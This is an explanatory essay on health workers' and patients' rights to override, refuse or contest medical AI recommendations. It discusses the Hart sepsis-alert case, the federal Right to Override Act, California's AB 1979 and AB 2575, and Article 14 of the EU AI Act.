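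Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) discuss several ways to spread the cost, including insurance and indemnification, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to pay for injuries caused by the model's errors. They also consider no-fault schemes, which compensate injured patients from a fund without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Such a scheme would help the 20 patients in the earlier example who had no claim against their doctors. But developers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent injuries if they didn't have to pay more when their models caused more of them.

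Prescribers in the US survey by LaRocco and colleagues also thought that developers, regulators and health systems should bear much of the responsibility. A proposal in California would limit the defences that developers can use. Sharing liability makes it fairer to ask clinicians to follow a model, because they are no longer solely liable for its errors. A hospital that requires staff to follow the output should bear most of the liability, because staff no longer have the control that would justify blaming them.

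## The right to refuse a model's recommendation

Adam Hart, a nurse in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, was about to take charge of an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The protocol required him to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. But when he examined her, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard them stepped in and changed the treatment.

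The published accounts differ on what the doctor ordered. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), which carries an Associated Press report, describes a slow infusion of fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Both accounts seem to rely on Hart's recollection. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists the alert's developer as unknown, so outsiders can't check how accurate the alert usually was.

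Hart objected to the fluid that the protocol prescribed after an alert. He may not have disagreed with the alert itself, since the woman could well have had sepsis. A right to disagree with a model's prediction would have helped him little unless it also covered the treatment that the prediction triggered.

### Four different rights

People use "the right to refuse" for at least four things.

| Right | Who holds it | What it would mean in the dialysis case |
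|---|---|---|
| To override one output | Clinician | Hart withholds the fluid and calls a doctor |
| Not to use a tool | Clinician | Hart works without looking at sepsis alerts |
| Protection from retaliation | Clinician | The hospital may not punish Hart for withholding the fluid |
| To refuse or contest AI involvement | Patient | The woman asks for an assessment without the software, or challenges its result |

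A clinician's right to override a recommendation extends only as far as their licence. Hart could decline to start the fluid, but he could not prescribe dopamine, so a doctor still had to decide what the woman would get instead.

The power to override a recommendation and protection from retaliation depend on each other. A nurse who is free to override an alert, but may lose her preferred shifts for doing so, will hesitate. If the hospital can't punish her but can give the task to a colleague who will follow the protocol, she keeps her job, but the patient still gets the fluid she refused to give.

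A right not to use a tool at all is harder to defend. A doctor may decide that a laboratory result is misleading, but few people would let her refuse to look at laboratory results. A clinician who never looks at a model's output avoids automation bias but also misses its correct warnings. If she objects that the model is bad, her objection probably applies to every patient on the ward, and it makes more sense for the hospital and its staff to settle it once than for each clinician to decide alone.

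### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, would create two of these rights in federal law: the right to override a model's output and the right to do so without retaliation. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. Employers would have to let a health professional override an output in good time if the professional judges at the time that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. The professional would not have to give a reason or show that the judgement was reasonable, and a permitted override would remain permitted even if the result was bad.

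The bill covers more software than its title suggests. It includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so a simple points score such as NEWS would probably count. Besides doctors and nurses, it covers people such as home health aides and the licensed staff who decide for insurers whether to pay for a treatment.

Employers could not punish an override with dismissal, a heavier work schedule, a bad performance review or the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients. The Department of Labor could fine them up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times as much for repeat violations, and workers could sue. The protection would cover a nurse who withheld fluid against an alert's advice, but not one disciplined for following a bad alert.

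Employers would also have to set up a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, and include any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least every three months to review how the employer's policies were working and suggest improvements. The employer would have to consider these suggestions but would not have to adopt them.

The most unusual provision concerns override data, which the bill defines as any data on whether staff followed or departed from the software's output. Employers would have to forbid sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough for its members to be identified. They could still share it when telling a patient about a decision in her care, and in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any breach of the law.

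The bill would not protect anyone from a malpractice claim over an override, so a hospital could have to pay for the result of an override that it had no power to forbid or punish. Supporters can point out that hospitals already pay for many decisions that they leave to a doctor's judgement. However, a hospital can normally send a doctor a critical review after a bad decision, and the bill would make that risky if the decision was an override.

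### California's AB 1979

California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, AB 1979, on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Sheppard (2026) explains in *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*.

Summaries of AB 1979 differ on what it requires. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a duty to ensure that a clinician exercises independent judgement. *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), from the public radio station KALW, reported that a doctor or nurse must have the final say. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is weaker. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment"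 when AI decision support informs a patient's care.

A nurse who accepts every alert without thinking still has the ability to judge for herself. Her hospital could therefore comply with the enacted text, but it would break a rule that required her to exercise judgement each time.

An earlier version did contain such a rule. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April text, which required a hospital to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The California Hospital Association objected in its *AB 1979 oppose unless amended assembly floor alert* that this would make hospitals responsible for something only the individual practitioner could do or fail to do. The objection is fair when applied to a clinician's reasoning, but less convincing when applied to her working conditions, such as how many alerts she gets and how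 long she has for each, because the hospital controls those.

AB 1979 also forbids these organisations to let AI independently perform clinical tasks that require a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, in *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, gives prescribing and ordering tests as examples, but reports that it is unclear whether the law bars anything hospitals now do. Neither the bill's sponsor, a nurses' union, nor the office of the legislator who wrote it gave an example. In July, another union filed a complaint that could test the law. It alleges that an algorithm at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, works without a licensed clinician's supervision when it recommends a level of care to people seeking mental health treatment. Kaiser did not respond to questions about the complaint, but maintains that clinicians make its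 care decisions.

The law does not define "reasonable steps", and its new section on decision support does not mention retaliation. A California nurse in Hart's position could argue that a manager's order had taken away her ability to judge, but the section gives her no new claim against her employer. It relies mainly on the medical boards, which can act against physicians, and on other licensing boards, which can go to court if a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

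### California's AB 2575

Newsom vetoed AB 2575, the bill that would have protected overrides directly. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on her overriding or relying on the software's output. Unlike the Senate bill, it would have protected clinicians who followed the model as well as those who overrode it, though they would still have had to meet the standard of care. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

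In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, discussed the concern that the ban on retaliation might shift all professional accountability from workers to employers. The bill's author then limited the ban to retaliation based "solely" on an override or on reliance. According to Holland & Knight, one reason Newsom gave for vetoing the bill was that this standard was impractical.

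The standard would have been hard to apply. If a hospital had disciplined Hart and cited both the fluid he withheld and the way he spoke to the charge nurse, the override would not have been the sole reason, and he would have lost the protection. A ban on any retaliation in which the override played a part would protect him better, but it would also protect a careless nurse whose override was one of several failings.

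Newsom's other reason was that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. This objection is stronger, because a hospital that punished a dangerous override would defend itself by arguing that the nurse had fallen below the standard. A future bill could address it by having a medical panel or a licensing board decide whether the nurse had met the standard. Newsom praised the aims of AB 2575 and encouraged the legislature to return to the subject.

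AB 2575 would also have limited a defence open to developers and hospitals. Suppose a program recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse fails to notice, and the patient is injured. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the program was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the causal link between the developer's mistake and the injury. If a court agreed, the developer would pay nothing. The bill would have ruled out that argument but let the developer argue that the nurse was partly at fault, so a jury could divide the blame between them.

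Hospitals opposed the bill. A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the state's main medical association also opposed the bill, so the dispute was not simply between clinicians and their employers.

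Newsom signed two other laws that address some of the same issues. SB 503 requires developers to give hospitals documentation on training data, performance and bias, whereas AB 2575 would have let individual clinicians request such information. SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on software output. A hospital that used software to rank nurses by how often they rejected alerts would apparently need other evidence before punishing a nurse for a low ranking.

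### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

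Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 14 was due to apply to these products in August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to recognising a right not to use a tool, though only case by case. It also requires developers to plan for automation bias, whereas the American bills concentrate on what employers may do to staff. But the ability to reject an alert is of limited use to a nurse if her manager can punish her for doing so, and Article 14 does not prohibit such punishment.

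| | Status | Overrides | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act | Bill in Congress | Allowed if the clinician judges them appropriate | Banned for overrides |
| AB 1979 | Law from January 2027 | Employer must take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | Not covered |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Clinicians' use of their own judgement declared state policy | Banned if based solely on an override or on reliance |
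| Article 14 | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 | Software must make them possible | Not covered |

### What nurses' unions want

Nurses' unions have led the campaign for these protections in the United States. National Nurses United has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals. Euronews reports that the union's members want a say in how hospitals use AI and protection from discipline if they disregard automated advice. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and its members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI shortly after the legislature passed the bill.

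Some unions already have a say through their contracts. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who received the sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia, is also a union representative at UC Davis. Her union's contract allowed her to ask for a formal discussion before the hospital introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The nurses asked how well it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers.

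She also objected to the claim that the device would help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular danger for patients on her ward. The sensor does not measure early signs such as slurred speech and difficulty waking, and changes in pulse and breathing come late. The hospital dropped the device after trying it for about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

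The contract did not let the nurses block the device, and the trial may have done more than their objections to decide the outcome. Still, the case suggests why consultation can achieve more than individual overrides. Beebe's objection was about what the sensor could measure, so it applied to every patient on the ward. If nurses could only have rejected alerts one at a time, they would have had to repeat it hundreds of times.

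Unions also fear that hospitals will use AI to replace nurses, and a rule that a licensed person must make each decision protects jobs as well as patients. The rule may still be right, but the unions' interest in it is a reason to ask for evidence on each tool. Hospitals have the opposite interest, since they save money if software lets them employ fewer staff.

### Permission under pressure

Critics of a formal right to override a model's recommendations doubt that clinicians will have time to use it. Suppose a nurse disagrees with 12 alerts in a shift. Accepting one takes a minute, but overriding one takes ten, because she has to write down her reason and reach a doctor. If she has 30 minutes for all 12, she can override only two and has to accept the other ten against her own judgement, even though her employer allows her to override every one.

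The right to override an alert also doesn't spare clinicians the work of checking it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says it tests these systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

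Targets can discourage overrides even when no one is threatened. Suppose a hospital wants its wards to start treatment within an hour of 90% of sepsis alerts, but the treatment would be wrong for 20 of every 100 patients flagged. A ward that treated only the right patients would score 80% and miss the target. To reach it, the staff would have to treat at least ten of those 20 patients. The Senate bill would protect a nurse who overrode these alerts from a bad performance review, but it does not forbid a target for the whole ward.

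A formal right is still worth having. Hart won his argument because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A written right to withhold the fluid until a doctor had seen the patient would have let him insist on a medical decision without appearing to defy his manager. For such a right to be usable, a hospital would need to make overriding nearly as quick as accepting, keep a doctor available for urgent disagreements, and exclude justified overrides from its targets.

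### Requiring a reason

None of the three American bills requires clinicians to explain an override. Supporters of deference would add that duty, because a clinician who has to write down her reason may notice that she has no good one. The record would also help the hospital learn which overrides benefit patients. Hart could have written "dialysis patient", and a colleague could have checked it in seconds.

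One argument against requiring clinicians to explain themselves only when they override the model is that the extra time makes following it the easier choice, even when it is wrong. Clinicians in a hurry may also pick the first reason on the list, which fills the records with false explanations. A nurse whose worry is justified but hard to put into words might delay calling for help.

A sensible rule would require stronger reasons for dismissing an alarm than for raising one, because a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm. "Worried about this patient" should be enough to raise an alarm, but a clinician who dismisses one should have to give a fact that a colleague could check. In an emergency, she should act first and explain afterwards. The hospital could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where clinicians followed the model, so that they can't avoid questions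 by agreeing with it.

### Keeping override data private

Supporters of the Senate bill's privacy rule can argue that surveillance would defeat the right to override. A nurse who rejects 40% of alerts when her colleagues reject 20% may have more unusual patients or better judgement. But if managers can see these rates, she may start accepting alerts to lower hers.

Privacy can hide a clinician's mistakes or prejudice. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends a heart scan for 5,000 women and 5,000 men, divided equally among 50 doctors. One doctor rejects the recommendation three times as often for women as for men.

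| | Scans rejected for women | Scans rejected for men |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| The other 49 doctors | 490 of 4,900 | 490 of 4,900 |
| All doctors | 520 of 5,000 (10.4%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |

The doctor could give a plausible reason for each of the 30 decisions, and the pattern barely shows in the total. Only figures for individual doctors would reveal it. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether the hospital's own quality team could see those figures.

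Group figures are enough to reveal many of a model's faults. If most doctors reject its advice for patients with leukaemia, the hospital can see that something is wrong without knowing which doctors they were. The bill lets employers review how well the software performs, and requires them to consider feedback on outputs that staff often override. But the privacy rule could stop the hospital from sharing figures for small specialist wards with unusual patients, where a model is most likely to fail. If only four nurses care for leukaemia patients, people could easily guess whose overrides the figures describe.

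The exception for legal proceedings also weakens the rule for clinicians. A clinician's override data would stay private when it might help colleagues learn, but lawyers could use it once a patient sued. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a US law on reporting medical errors, does roughly the reverse. It encourages hospitals to send error reports to outside safety organisations for analysis, and generally keeps those reports out of court so that staff will report honestly.

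Override data could be handled the same way. A reviewer outside the clinician's line of management would see individual figures, adjust them for the kind of patients the clinician treats and discuss any odd pattern with the clinician. The reviewer would tell the hospital only if a serious pattern continued. Patients who sue would still need the medical record of their own case, but not the doctor's history of overrides with other patients. This would cost money, and staff would have to trust the reviewer, but the hospital could learn from overrides without holding each one against the clinician.

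### Patients' right to refuse or contest

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to refuse the use of AI in their care on three grounds: physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care and society. The last ground is unusual because it does not depend on whether the AI is worse for the patient. She might accept that it reads scans better than her doctor does and still refuse it because she fears that doctors will lose the skill.

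Patients may already refuse treatment for any reason, but a patient who refuses an AI reading of her scan, unlike one who refuses an operation, needs a doctor to do the work instead. If 500 patients a year did this and each reading took a radiologist ten minutes, the hospital would need about 83 extra hours of radiologists' time. Refusals add little work where radiologists read every scan anyway and AI only gives a second opinion. They add more as hospitals replace staff with software, which makes the right harder to honour and also gives patients more reason to want it.

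Refusal also makes little sense for some tools. An early warning score runs in the background for every patient on a ward, and a patient who opted out would mainly lose a safety check. She could object only if somebody told her about the score. Some American states now require health providers or insurers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

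In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm also defend a patient's more modest right to contest an AI's diagnosis. They argue that to do this, she needs to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the system and the clinicians divided the work. Clinicians need much the same information to decide whether to override a recommendation.

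A patient may also want to contest a clinician's refusal to follow the model. If software marks a woman's scan as suspicious and the radiologist dismisses the finding, she might want a second radiologist to read the scan, but she can ask for this only if she knows about the disagreement. The Senate bill would allow, but not require, a hospital to tell her.
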